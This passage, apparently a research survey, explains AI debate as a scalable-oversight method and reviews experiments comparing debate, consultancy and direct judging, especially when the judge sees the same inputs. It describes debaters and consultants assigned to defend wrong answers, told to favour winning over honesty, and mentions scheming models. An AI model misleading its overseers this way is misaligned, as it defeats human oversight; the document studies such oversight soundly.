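# Why debate adds little when the AI judge sees the same inputs as the debaters

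## How debate is compared with letting the judge answer alone

AI debate is a method for supervising an AI system that knows more, or reasons better, than its supervisor. Two models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, usually a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train models on tasks too hard for people to grade directly. Most experiments since then have not trained models this way, but have measured how often the judge picks the right answer after a debate compared with other methods.

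Such a method is needed because of how developers train current models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and training pushes the first model towards answers that would rate well. This works as long as the raters can tell a true answer from a false one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that when raters cannot do this, training teaches the model to sound truthful rather than to be truthful.

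A program can check whether code passes its tests, but no program can check a piece of creative writing or the design of an experiment. For tasks like these, developers rely on human experts, who are expensive, or on ratings by models, which are often unreliable (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*). A developer's strongest model also has no stronger model to grade it. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, which *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) defines as supervising AI systems more intelligent than humans. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, expect that evaluators will become non-experts overseeing experts. Experimenters simulate this with a strong model as the expert, a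 weaker model or a lay person as the judge, and questions whose answers the experimenters already know.

### What a second debater is supposed to add

Irving and colleagues start from tasks of increasing difficulty. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves. They cannot perform others, such as a backflip by an oddly shaped robot, but can recognise when they are done well. In the hardest tasks, an answer may have flaws too subtle for a person to spot. Another model could point out a flaw, but its criticism might be false too, so the first model needs a chance to reply. In their example, Alice proposes a holiday in Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until neither can add anything that would change the judge's mind. The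 proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, a model trained to win debates does best by telling the truth. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical question to be tested in each setting.

"AI Safety via Debate" draws an analogy with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. It models the human judge as a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. Working alone, H computes H(q) and can solve the problems in the class P. If one powerful agent supplies a solution x, the judge can settle whether ∃x H(q, x), which covers the class NP. With two opponents who alternate, the outcome is ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …). This means that Alice has a statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has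 a further statement, and so on, until the judge sides with her. Given polynomially many turns and optimal play, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which contains both P and NP.

Suppose, for example, that Alice states how many primes lie below some enormous number. The judge cannot count them but can test whether any single number is prime. Alice must also state the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half counts is wrong, and Bob says which. They keep halving the range Bob picks until one number is left, which the judge tests. The judge has the complete question from the start and lacks only the computing power to answer it, so in theory debate can help even when the debaters have no information that the judge lacks. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since real models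 do not play optimally and real judges make mistakes.

### One question under three protocols

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the exam-style benchmark MMLU. One of its sample questions is how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, with the options 75, 76, 22 and 23. The answer is 76, because both ends of the list count. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested all the protocols below on MMLU questions, and this description follows their set-up unless it names another. Suppose they have cut the options to 75 and 76.

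In direct answering, the judge receives the question and the two options, numbered 1 and 2, with a reminder that their order is random. It gets no help from any other model. It outputs only the number of the option it picks, except in one variant where it writes out its reasoning first.

In consultancy, a stronger model acts as the consultant. It sees exactly what the judge sees, but the experimenters also tell it which answer to defend, such as 75. It first plans in a passage that the judge never reads, then writes an argument of at most 150 words, perhaps saying that 100 minus 25 is 75. The judge then asks a question, such as whether the subtraction has counted the number 25 itself. The consultant has to keep defending 75 in its reply, and the experimenters instruct it to put winning ahead of absolute honesty. After three rounds, the judge picks option 1 or option 2. The experimenters then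 run a separate consultancy on the same question in which the consultant defends 76.

In debate, two copies of the stronger model argue under the names Alice and Bob, with Alice defending the first option and Bob the second. They write their opening arguments at the same time, so neither can respond to the other. Before the second round, each reads the opening arguments and is prompted to list the biggest flaws in its opponent's case. Bob, defending 76, might point out that the list 25, 26 contains two numbers even though 26 minus 25 is 1. In the third round, each answers the other's criticisms. The judge asks no questions and picks option 1 or option 2 after reading the transcript, which leaves out the debaters' private planning.

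Other experiments vary the details. Michael and colleagues used human judges, who could question the debaters and decide when to stop, though each extra round slightly reduced their score. Khan and colleagues gave a consultant 300 words a turn and each debater 150, so that the judge read the same amount under both protocols. When the inputs are shared, the judge has the full question and both options under all three protocols, which differ only in the text that the stronger model adds.

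### Two options and assigned sides

A debate between two models needs two answers, and most benchmarks offer four. Kenton and colleagues kept the correct answer and drew one of the wrong ones at random, so a question's difficulty depended on which wrong answer was drawn. If the correct answer is 76, someone who subtracts too quickly might choose 75, but almost nobody would choose 22. Two other studies, by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues, instead kept the most tempting wrong answer. Michael and colleagues identified it from the votes of annotators who had read the source text.

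With two options in random order, a judge that guesses is right 50% of the time, compared with 25% on the original four. This raises scores and leaves less room for debate to improve them. A judge that can answer 60% of the questions correctly and guesses on the rest scores 60 + 40/4 = 70% with four options and 60 + 40/2 = 80% with two, so the most that debate could add falls from 30 points to 20. A model's published MMLU score therefore cannot serve as the baseline, and the experimenters have to test the judge again on the two-option version.

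Each protocol is scored by judge accuracy, the share of the judge's final picks that match the benchmark's answer key. Model judges often favour whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second, so experimenters randomise the order or judge each debate twice with the order swapped. Small differences in accuracy are also hard to detect with small samples. Kenton and colleagues drew 128 questions from each benchmark. With 128 independent judgments and an accuracy of 80%, the 95% margin of error is about seven points either way. Using the same questions under every protocol reduces the uncertainty about the difference between protocols, but a gain of two or three points on a single benchmark is still weak evidence.

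Experimenters assign each debater an answer to defend, regardless of which answer it would have given on its own. In the original proposal, each agent stated its own answer, but two copies of one model would usually give the same answer and have nothing to debate. Assignment guarantees that every transcript has one advocate for the right answer and one for the wrong answer, so the judge cannot infer anything from the mere fact that a capable model is defending an answer. Assignment also seems a natural precaution if a model might be scheming, that is, pursuing its own aims while appearing to cooperate. Roger (2024) makes this point in *Open consultancy*, but then argues that letting the model choose what to argue for can work. In open consultancy, the consultant defends the answer it prefers, and in open debate, one of the two debaters has the same freedom.

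The drawback of assigning sides is that one debater must usually argue against the answer it would have given. Developers train their models to be honest, which Kenton and colleagues acknowledge may handicap the debater arguing the false side. Carro and colleagues worried that their debaters would converge and say the same thing in different words, so they required each to keep to one consistent line of argument throughout.

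### Which baseline counts

Consultancy was introduced in these experiments as a stand-in for worst-case RLHF. Michael and colleagues wanted a single expert whom the judge could not trust, and they made the consultant defend the wrong answer exactly half the time so that both answers would be equally likely to be correct at the start, as they are in debate. Consultancy also resembles ordinary chatbot use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

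Consultancy is a weak baseline for debate. Let t be the rate at which the judge sides with a consultant who defends the right answer, and f the rate at which it sides with one who defends the wrong answer. If each question is run once with each kind of consultant, the judge's accuracy is ½t + ½(1 − f). A judge that believes everything has t = f = 1 and scores 50%, however much it knows. If that judge would have scored 80% on its own, consultancy has lowered its accuracy by 30 points. If the consultant instead chooses its side, and chooses correctly on 90% of the questions, the same judge scores 90%. The consultancy score therefore depends heavily on how often the experimenters make the consultant defend a wrong answer. Elasky and colleagues call consultancy artificially weak when the consultant must defend an answer it would not endorse, and Kenton and colleagues concede that the even split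 probably makes their own baseline easy to beat. When debate scores higher than consultancy, the reason may only be that a misleading consultant lowered the judge's accuracy.

When the judge answers directly, no other model advises it, so the result reflects only its own knowledge and reasoning. This takes a single query to the weaker model. If debate does not improve on this baseline, the arguments have not made the judge more accurate. Carro and colleagues ask each judge for an answer and a confidence rating both before and after it reads the debate. This allows the comparison and also shows which individual judgments changed, and in which direction.

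The direct-answer baseline depends on what the judge can see. When a question concerns a story that only the debaters have read, there are two versions of the baseline. A judge without the story can do little more than guess, while the accuracy of a judge with the story is roughly the best that can be expected from debate. Kenton and colleagues would see strong evidence for debate if debate clearly beat the judge without the story, and stronger evidence still if it matched the judge with the story. When the judge sees the same inputs as the debaters, there is only one baseline, and debate has to improve on a judge that already has all the information.

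### The benchmarks

Five benchmarks recur in these experiments.

- **QuALITY**, by Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), in *QuALITY*, has four-option questions on texts of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), about half of them too hard for people who have only 45 seconds to skim. In most debate experiments only the debaters see the text, and debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read it too.
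- **MMLU** has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law.
- **TruthfulQA**, by Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, has 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis.
- **GPQA** has very hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics, written so that a web search does not easily settle them.
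- **MMMU**, by Yue, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *MMMU*, has about 11,500 college-level questions that combine text with images such as charts, maps and chemical structures. Most are multiple choice, and in the debate experiments of Kenton and colleagues the judge sees the same images as the debaters.

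## What sharing the inputs removes and what it leaves

A debater can have two kinds of advantage over the judge. It may have material that the judge has not seen, such as a story, an image or an expert's explanation (an information gap), or it may get more out of the same material (a capability gap). Showing the judge the debater's inputs removes the information gap but leaves the capability gap.

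In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, the debaters' advantage over the judges was almost entirely information. The judges could not read the story but were "otherwise as capable" as the debaters, and in some runs GPT-4-Turbo filled both roles. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that later models may also surpass their overseers in other ways. Kenton and colleagues call the withheld text an artificial limit because they expect the long-run differences between people and superhuman AI to include mathematics, logic, creativity and factual knowledge.

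### Knowledge, reasoning and perception

A capability gap may consist of knowledge that the debater gained in training and the judge did not, such as the boiling point of a liquid.

A gap in reasoning is easiest to see when the question contains every fact needed. PrOntoQA, one of the benchmarks that Kenton and colleagues used, lists statements such as "Fae is a cat" together with general rules, and asks whether some conclusion about Fae follows. The judge chooses between a correct chain of reasoning and the same chain with "is" and "is not" exchanged. General knowledge doesn't help, so a judge that picks the wrong chain has made a mistake in logic.

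Two models can also perceive the same image differently. For example, one may misread the height of a bar in a chart that the other reads correctly.

Most questions, such as hard chemistry problems, require both knowledge and reasoning, and a judge's wrong answer does not show which it lacked. Experimenters can measure the combined gap between debater and judge by having both models answer the same questions alone. Elasky and colleagues did this with ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from example grids. Their debater, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5% of the puzzles and their judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%, although each had the complete puzzle. On programming problems, their debaters led their judges by only 9 to 13 percentage points. Carro and colleagues instead relied on public leaderboards, which they argue capture a broad notion of capability, including persuasiveness.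 However, a leaderboard cannot show how far apart two models are on the particular questions under debate.

### Hard cases

*BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) collects yes/no questions that people asked of their own accord and pairs each with a Wikipedia passage. Kenton and colleagues gave the passage to the debaters and withheld it from the judge, which created an information gap. That gap may matter little, because language models probably know many of the answers already, and Kenton and colleagues list the passage as possibly unnecessary. The size of the gap is the difference between the judge's accuracy with the passage and without it. But a judge that scores 62% without the passage may know nothing about the subject, because always giving the more common answer is right on 62% of the original BoolQ questions.

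Kenton and colleagues also ran the GPQA science questions in two versions, one where everyone saw only the question and the options, and one where the debaters also saw an expert's explanation of the correct answer. The second version adds an information gap to any existing capability gap between the models, so a larger gain from debate there could come simply from debaters passing on the explanation.

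A judge who may read the whole text but has too little time has a capability gap, since nothing is withheld. In practice, this resembles a hidden text, and debate could help, because a debater can point to a passage that the judge would never have reached. Unlike with a hidden text, the judge can then look up the passage and read what surrounds it. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) put people in this position and found that the debaters' arguments did not help them. In pilot tests, it made virtually no difference whether they had 60 or 120 seconds. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, and people still did about as well without the arguments as with them.

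Irving and colleagues discuss a more extreme version, a question about a ten-gigapixel picture of the sky that no person could take in. The debaters would reveal small regions of it to the judge. If the judge sees only those regions, it lacks information the debaters have, even though its limited capacity is the reason for showing it so little. Irving and colleagues restricted the judge in the same way in their experiment with images of digits.

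Tools can create either an information gap or a reasoning gap between the debaters and the judge. Kenton and colleagues also suggest making debaters stronger than the judge by giving them search tools or code execution. If a debater searches the web before its second speech and finds a relevant page, it now has information that the judge lacks, even though both started with the same question. If the debater instead runs a program on the numbers in the question, its advantage is in reasoning, because the output follows from the shared inputs.

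The most awkward case is a debater who remembers a fact that the judge never learned. To the judge, it makes no difference whether the debater recalls a boiling point from training or reads it off a hidden page. It counts as a gap in knowledge here because the experimenters have withheld nothing and have no document to hand over. In the experiments with hidden texts, software checked that each quoted passage occurred in the text and marked it as verified, but no comparable check exists for a memory. If Alice says the liquid boils at 78 degrees and Bob says 87, the judge has no way to choose between them. Irving and colleagues make the same point with a coin toss, where two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether the coin landed heads if the judge never sees it. Kenton and colleagues read 12 TruthfulQA debates that their strongest judge had got wrong and found one that was impossible to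 decide without verified outside information.

### The argument that debate must add nothing

Debating the inputs can seem like an obvious waste of effort if the judge has all of them. The full argument for this view has three premises.

1. The debaters compute everything they say from the shared inputs and from what they know.
2. The judge has those inputs.
3. The judge knows as much as the debaters and can work out as much.

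It follows that the transcript cannot change the probabilities of an ideal judge:

P(answer | input, knowledge, transcript) = P(answer | input, knowledge)

Bayes' rule shows why. Write A for the answer, X for the input, K for the knowledge and T for the transcript. Then

P(A | X, K, T) = P(A | X, K) × P(T | A, X, K) / P(T | X, K).

The fraction is the probability of this transcript if A is the right answer, divided by its overall probability. Once the input and the knowledge are fixed, the transcript can vary only through the random choice of words and the coin toss that assigns the sides. Neither depends on which answer is right, so the fraction equals 1. An ideal judge could have written both sides' speeches before the debate began. The random assignment of sides matters because if Alice always defended the right answer and the judge knew it, the names alone would reveal the answer.

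Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a general version for systems in which several models exchange messages. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything available to a single model, and M the messages that a group of models computes from C. The data processing inequality, a standard result of information theory, states that

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

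where I(Y; C) is the mutual information, the number of bits that C reveals about Y. Their argument about error rates is simple. A single model with C could generate the same messages itself and then decide exactly as the group would, so its lowest achievable error rate cannot be higher than the group's.

A debate judge reads both the question and the transcript, so the value of the debate depends on how much information the transcript adds about the answer beyond the question, or I(Y; T | X). *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) analyses debate in these terms: the more information the messages add to the input, the lower the error rate the judge can achieve. For a judge who meets all three premises, the transcript adds no information.

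Tran and Kiela also tested debate on questions that required several steps, using one model for every role so all participants were equally capable. Every system had the same total budget of reasoning tokens. With 500 tokens, a single model answered 39.0% correctly on average, and two debaters, with a third copy combining their answers, got 38.0%. With only 100 tokens, debate did better, with 37.0% to the single model's 29.0%. Tran and Kiela observe that models produce no useful reasoning on so small a budget. Such a model is far from the ideal reasoner that the argument assumes.

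*Debate or Vote* (2025) contains a related theorem about models that discuss a question as equals, without a judge. If a model's neighbours believe in the correct answer as strongly, on average, as the model does, another round of discussion leaves its expected belief unchanged. A particular discussion may raise or lower that belief, but discussion does not tend to move it towards the truth.

A further result seems to point the same way but concerns a different comparison. Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, proves that debate has no advantage when the two debaters have the same knowledge. In this model a fixed rule scores every possible output. Let K_A be the best score that the stronger debater can reach alone, and let η be the value of what only the other debater knows. The advantage of debate is

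Δ = √(K_A² + η²) − K_A.

If K_A is 0.6, the advantage is 0.008 when η is 0.1 and 0.249 when η is 0.6. Two copies of one model, the usual arrangement in debate experiments, have η = 0 and so no advantage. But Young measures the gain over the better debater working alone, while the experiments on weak judges measure it over the judge working alone. A judge can learn a great deal from two debaters even when they can't learn anything from each other.

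### Where a weaker judge breaks the argument

Experimenters choose a weaker judge precisely so that the third premise will be false. How it fails depends on the kind of gap.

If the debaters know facts that the judge does not, their statements depend on those facts. The fraction in Bayes' rule may then no longer equal 1, and even a perfect reasoner in the judge's place could learn from the transcript. If the debaters and the judge differ only in reasoning, the fraction still equals 1 for an ideal reasoner. But the actual judge has not reached the probabilities an ideal reasoner would assign, and an argument may bring it closer to them.

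A model that misperceives its input or reads it hurriedly fits a description from Tran and Kiela, who treat a model that uses its context C poorly as if it had only a damaged copy. The data processing inequality limits the messages to the information in the complete C, which can be more than the damaged copy contains. Messages from a model that reads the input well can therefore supply information that the other model was given but missed.

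So shared inputs alone do not imply that debate gains nothing. That conclusion also needs the third premise, which is closest to true when the judge is the same model as the debaters. For this reason, Kenton and colleagues regard tests with such a judge as uninformative about scalable oversight. A weaker judge does not guarantee a gain either, since it may be unable to follow or check what the debaters tell it.

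### Usable information

Philosophers call the difficulty behind the third premise the problem of logical omniscience. Many formal theories of knowledge imply that anyone who knows some facts also knows everything that follows from them. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) objects that a person can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win. Mutual information misdescribes real reasoners in the same way, because it counts whatever an observer with unlimited computing power could extract.

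Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, built a measure that depends on the observer. Let V be the set of prediction rules that the observer is able to use. A rule looks at X and assigns a probability to each possible value of Y. Its surprise is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true value, so a confident correct prediction has a surprise near zero. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average surprise that any rule in V achieves when it sees X, and H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest without X. The usable information in X about Y is the difference:

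I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible rule, this equals ordinary mutual information, but for a limited observer it can be far smaller. Xu and colleagues give the example of a message encrypted with the RSA cipher under a known public key. With unlimited computing power, anyone could recover the original from the encrypted version, so both carry the same mutual information about any question about the message. A reader who cannot break the cipher learns a great deal from the original but almost nothing from the encrypted version. Decryption therefore creates usable information without adding ordinary information, so the data processing inequality does not hold for usable information.

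For debate, the relevant quantity is how much the transcript adds for a judge who already has the question. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) calls this kind of quantity usable conditional information. If T is the transcript, the quantity is H_V(Y | X) − H_V(Y | X, T), which can be positive even when I(Y; T | X) is zero.

For example, suppose the question is whether 1591 has a prime factor ending in 7. The number determines the answer, so an ideal reasoner has no uncertainty after reading the question. Suppose the judge can multiply and recognise small primes but cannot find factors, and that half the numbers in the test have such a factor. The judge then gives yes and no a probability of ½ each, and its surprise at the right answer is −log₂ ½ = 1 bit.

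Alice, defending no, says that 1591 is prime, in which case its only prime factor ends in 1. The judge has no quick way to test this. Bob, defending yes, says that 1591 is 37 × 43. The judge computes (40 − 3)(40 + 3) = 1600 − 9 = 1591, which shows that Alice's claim is false and that 1591 has a prime factor, 37, ending in 7. The judge's probability for yes rises to about 1 and its surprise falls to about zero. The transcript has supplied one bit of usable information, although all the information in it already followed from the number.

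Bob's factors decided the debate. Without them, his assertion that the answer is yes would only have cancelled out Alice's assertion that it is no. The number comes from an example by the philosopher Stalnaker, discussed in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. Most people can confirm that 43 × 37 is 1591 but cannot readily say what the prime factors of 1591 are. The same difference between finding factors and checking them exists for much larger numbers. *New RSA number factored* reports that in September 2026 Eric Lu factored RSA-260, a 260-digit challenge number that is the product of two large primes. Finding the primes was a record at the time, but any laptop can multiply them and confirm the result in an instant.

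Xu and colleagues' measure can never be negative, because they assume that an observer can always ignore what it reads. Real judges may not be able to. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a version that applies to single cases and can be negative, when the model would have predicted better without the input. If Bob had missed the factors and Alice had persuaded the judge to lower its probability of yes from 0.5 to 0.2, the transcript would have been worth log₂(0.2/0.5), or about −1.3 bits.

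*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea that computation can create information for limited observers. One example is AlphaZero, a program that learned superhuman play from the rules of a game, without human data. By classical measures of information, it learned almost nothing, because its skill follows from the rules and a short training algorithm. Finzi and colleagues conclude that those measures miss something real. A debater does something similar on a small scale when it works out a consequence of a question that takes many steps to derive and states it in a form the judge can check.

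### The limited judge in the original theory

In the theory of Irving and colleagues, as in their prime-counting example, the judge has the whole question and lacks only computing power, so the benefit of debate comes entirely from the gap in reasoning between debaters and judge.

In the board game Go, a novice and a champion see the same stones and can know the same rules, but the novice still cannot tell which side is winning. If two strong programs play on from that position, the novice can watch to the end and count the score. Which side is really winning depends on every possible continuation, and there are far too many to examine. The novice sees only one, but each program has chosen its moves to expose any mistake by the other.

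In the original theory, an honest debater could need to take exponentially many steps. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomially many, even against a dishonest opponent who uses exponentially many. The 2018 theorem states that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge for which debate works. The proof may therefore use a judge that suits the problem, while an experimenter has to use a language model or a person with whatever abilities they have.

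## How debate helps when the judge cannot see the evidence

Debate has succeeded most clearly on questions about a text that only the debaters can read. Most of the evidence comes from the QuALITY dataset and one experimental design, which researchers have reused since 2023 with small changes.

### The hidden-story design

Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both took their questions from QuALITY's science-fiction stories, which are from Project Gutenberg, an online library of out-of-copyright books. Khan and colleagues' stories have a median length of about 7,000 tokens. Most date from the 1950s to the 1970s, so few judges will have read them, and general knowledge is little help with invented events. A model might have been trained on the stories, so Khan and colleagues also asked their model judges the questions without the story or a debate. The judges scored 48%, about the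 same as guessing.

Khan and colleagues kept a question only if every annotator with unlimited time answered it correctly and fewer than half of those with 45 seconds did. The annotators with unlimited time also had to agree that the question was answerable and unambiguous, and to rate it as needing a fair amount of context. This filter selects questions that are easy with the story and very hard without it, which leaves debate a lot of room to help.

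*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) illustrates this design with a debate about why the family in a story is travelling together. Both debaters have the whole story, while the judge has only the question and two answers: the family are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, or they hope to make money. The first debater quotes a character called Reba, who expects them to build up a community and have plenty of babies. The second quotes Grampa, who boasts of having made a hundred million dollars. In the next turn, the first debater calls Grampa's remark a personal grievance, and the second replies that Reba was talking only about having children. The judge then has to choose without seeing the text around either quotation.

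A debater in this position could invent a plot in which its answer is right. To prevent this, Khan and colleagues told the debaters to put their quotations between special markers. A program checks whether each quotation appears word for word in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and labels it as verified or unverified. The researchers told the judge to trust only verified quotations.

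The program checks that the quoted words occur in the text, but not what they mean there. Kenton and colleagues used the same kind of check in a debate on whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct. One debater argued that they are the same, citing the article's statement that the common bile duct forms where the cystic duct joins another duct. That statement is correct but implies that the ducts are different, so a judge still has to work out what follows from a verified quotation.

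### How much the judge gains

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, who took turns debating and judging. They also ran debates and consultancies with GPT-4 as the expert and humans as judges. Khan and colleagues used only models as debaters. The model wrote 16 drafts of each speech, and a second model that could not see the story picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. Their 21 human judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions.

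| Study | Judge | Debaters | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate | Judge with the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | About 50% | 74% (96 sessions) | 84% (154 sessions) | About 92.5% (estimate) |
| Michael and colleagues | People | GPT-4 | About 50% | 80% (76 sessions) | 78% (87 sessions) | About 92.5% (estimate) |
| Khan and colleagues | People | GPT-4-Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% |
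| Khan and colleagues | Model | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

Some of these baselines are rough. Michael and colleagues asked each judge for a probability before the debate began, rather than testing unaided judges separately. In 91% of debates, that probability was between 45% and 55%, so the judges began with almost no idea which answer was right. Khan and colleagues did test unaided people, but on a different set of 24 questions, which makes the 28-point gain for human judges approximate. Their figure for people with the story comes from QuALITY's annotators.

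Even so, the gains over the judge alone are large. Khan and colleagues express them as the share of the gap between the unaided judge and the judge with the story that a protocol closes:

(accuracy with the protocol − accuracy alone) / (accuracy with the story − accuracy alone).

For the model judge in the table, this is (76 − 48)/(92.5 − 48), or about 63%. Khan and colleagues report 60% on a larger set of 400 questions, where debate again beat consultancy with every model judge they tried.

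Accuracy does not measure how confident the judge was. Michael and colleagues scored their judges by the base-2 logarithm of the final probability they gave the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who stayed at 50% and stopped immediately would score −1. Only debates between people beat that on average, at −0.89. Debates between copies of GPT-4 averaged −1.20, and consultancies with people averaged −1.24. Judges in those two settings were usually right, but they were sometimes confidently wrong, which lowers this score sharply.

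Arnesen and colleagues tested whether training makes debaters more useful. They first trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on transcripts of earlier debates. Then they had it debate copies of itself, generated alternative speeches at each turn, and trained it to prefer the speeches that left the judge more confident in its side. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained separately on human judgments. The debaters' reward did not depend on which answer was correct, but judge accuracy on 433 test questions still rose by 4 percentage points between the first stage of training and the last. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge produced no such improvement.

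### Quotations or arguments

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) also uses the hidden-story design, arguing that a judge who sees only the transcript must decide on the quality of the arguments, so the result depends more on how well the debaters reason. The best evidence against this is an experiment by Khan and colleagues, who ran debates and consultancies with GPT-4-Turbo in every role. The experts could give only quotations in one version, only arguments in another, and both in a third. In both debate and consultancy, judges were most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone.

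So adding arguments to the quotations made the judge less accurate. Khan and colleagues explain that free text helps the debater defending the wrong answer, because it is easier to lie in an argument than in an exact quotation. When the story supports one answer, the honest side also has better passages to quote. The instruction to trust only verified quotations probably strengthened the effect. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the judge's accuracy on QuALITY comes more from verified quotations than from argument. They doubt that people overseeing a superhuman system would have a check as convenient as string matching.

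The judges' mistakes fit this account. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of every debate that a human judge had got wrong and found that in 67% of them the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly. Often the debater never quoted a passage in the story that would have settled the question. In a survey, 81% of the judges who replied said they relied mostly on the quotations. Training also led Arnesen and colleagues' debaters to include 96% more quoted words in their speeches.

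Accuracy also depends on who picks the passages, not just on how much is quoted. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average and human debaters only 3.5%, yet the judges were ten percentage points more accurate after debates. A consultant defending the wrong answer can leave out whatever contradicts it, while an opponent in a debate has a strong incentive to supply that evidence. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the consultancies that misled the judge, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence from the consultant.

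Arnesen and colleagues measured how much of debate's advantage comes from hearing both sides and how much from the replies. They compared four arrangements:

- With a single consultant, judges were 68% accurate.
- When the judge rated two separate consultancies, one for each answer, and the experimenters averaged the ratings, accuracy was 72%.
- When the judge read both consultants' speeches side by side, it was 75%.
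- In a full debate, where each side could also read and answer the other, it was 77%.

Seven of the nine points between the first arrangement and the last therefore came without either expert seeing the other's case. The remaining two may not be due to refutation either. The debaters had trained against an opponent and the consultants had not, which Arnesen and colleagues suggest could explain the gap.

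### Why more rounds did not help

The debaters cannot answer each other until the second round, so if refutation helped judges much, accuracy should rise after the first round. Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds and found that model judges did best after one or two. With more rounds, stronger judges held steady and weaker ones such as GPT-3.5-Turbo became clearly less accurate. Khan and colleagues had chosen three rounds for their main experiments because that was the fewest that let each debater criticise and then defend.

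Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round of debate and three, and Arnesen and colleagues' judges were as accurate after one turn as after two. A more recent post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, reports that rebuttals also added nothing beyond the opening speeches in code and logic tasks.

This may be because the debaters refute each other badly or because the judge ignores good refutations. Arnesen and colleagues could not tell which was true of their own experiment. Some of Khan and colleagues' evidence suggests the debaters are at fault, since they often repeated quotations instead of bringing new ones. Michael and colleagues' results give some reason to think replies can matter when the debaters are good. In a quarter of the debates that their human judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after the opening statements, before either debater could expose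 a false claim. But nobody reran those debates with a second round, so it's unclear how many mistakes a reply would have prevented.

On the present evidence, debate about a story the judge cannot see helps mainly by finding relevant passages. Two debaters arguing for opposite answers each search a long text for passages that support their side, and the judge compares what they find. This is useful, but narrower than the original proposal, in which the debaters expose flaws in each other's reasoning.

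### When the judge reads the article

Kenton and colleagues tested whether the QuALITY result extends to other texts. Besides QuALITY, they used BoolQ and the version of GPQA with an expert's explanation. They call these extractive tasks because the debaters extract passages from a source. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

On the three tasks combined, debate made three of the four judges significantly more accurate than they were alone without the article. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did no better with a debate than alone. Stronger debaters also made more difference on these tasks than on closed questions. Kenton and colleagues think this is because the judge depends on the debaters for information.

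Every judge did best when it read the article and answered without a debate. Even Gemma 7B did better with the article than with a stronger model's account of it. This would be expected if a debate gives the judge only a small selection of the text, half of it chosen by a debater trying to mislead. An overseer that can read the source should do so. Hiding the article simulates cases where the overseer cannot read the source.

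Showing the judge the text also leaves debate less room to improve the judge's accuracy. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the model judge scored 48% without the story and 92.5% with it, so debate could add at most 52 points without the story and 7.5 with it.

The advantage can vanish entirely even if debate is just as good at correcting mistakes. Call the share of the judge's wrong answers that debate turns right its repair rate, and the share of right answers that it turns wrong its harm rate. If the judge's accuracy alone is b, the gain from debate is

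(1 − b) × repair rate − b × harm rate.

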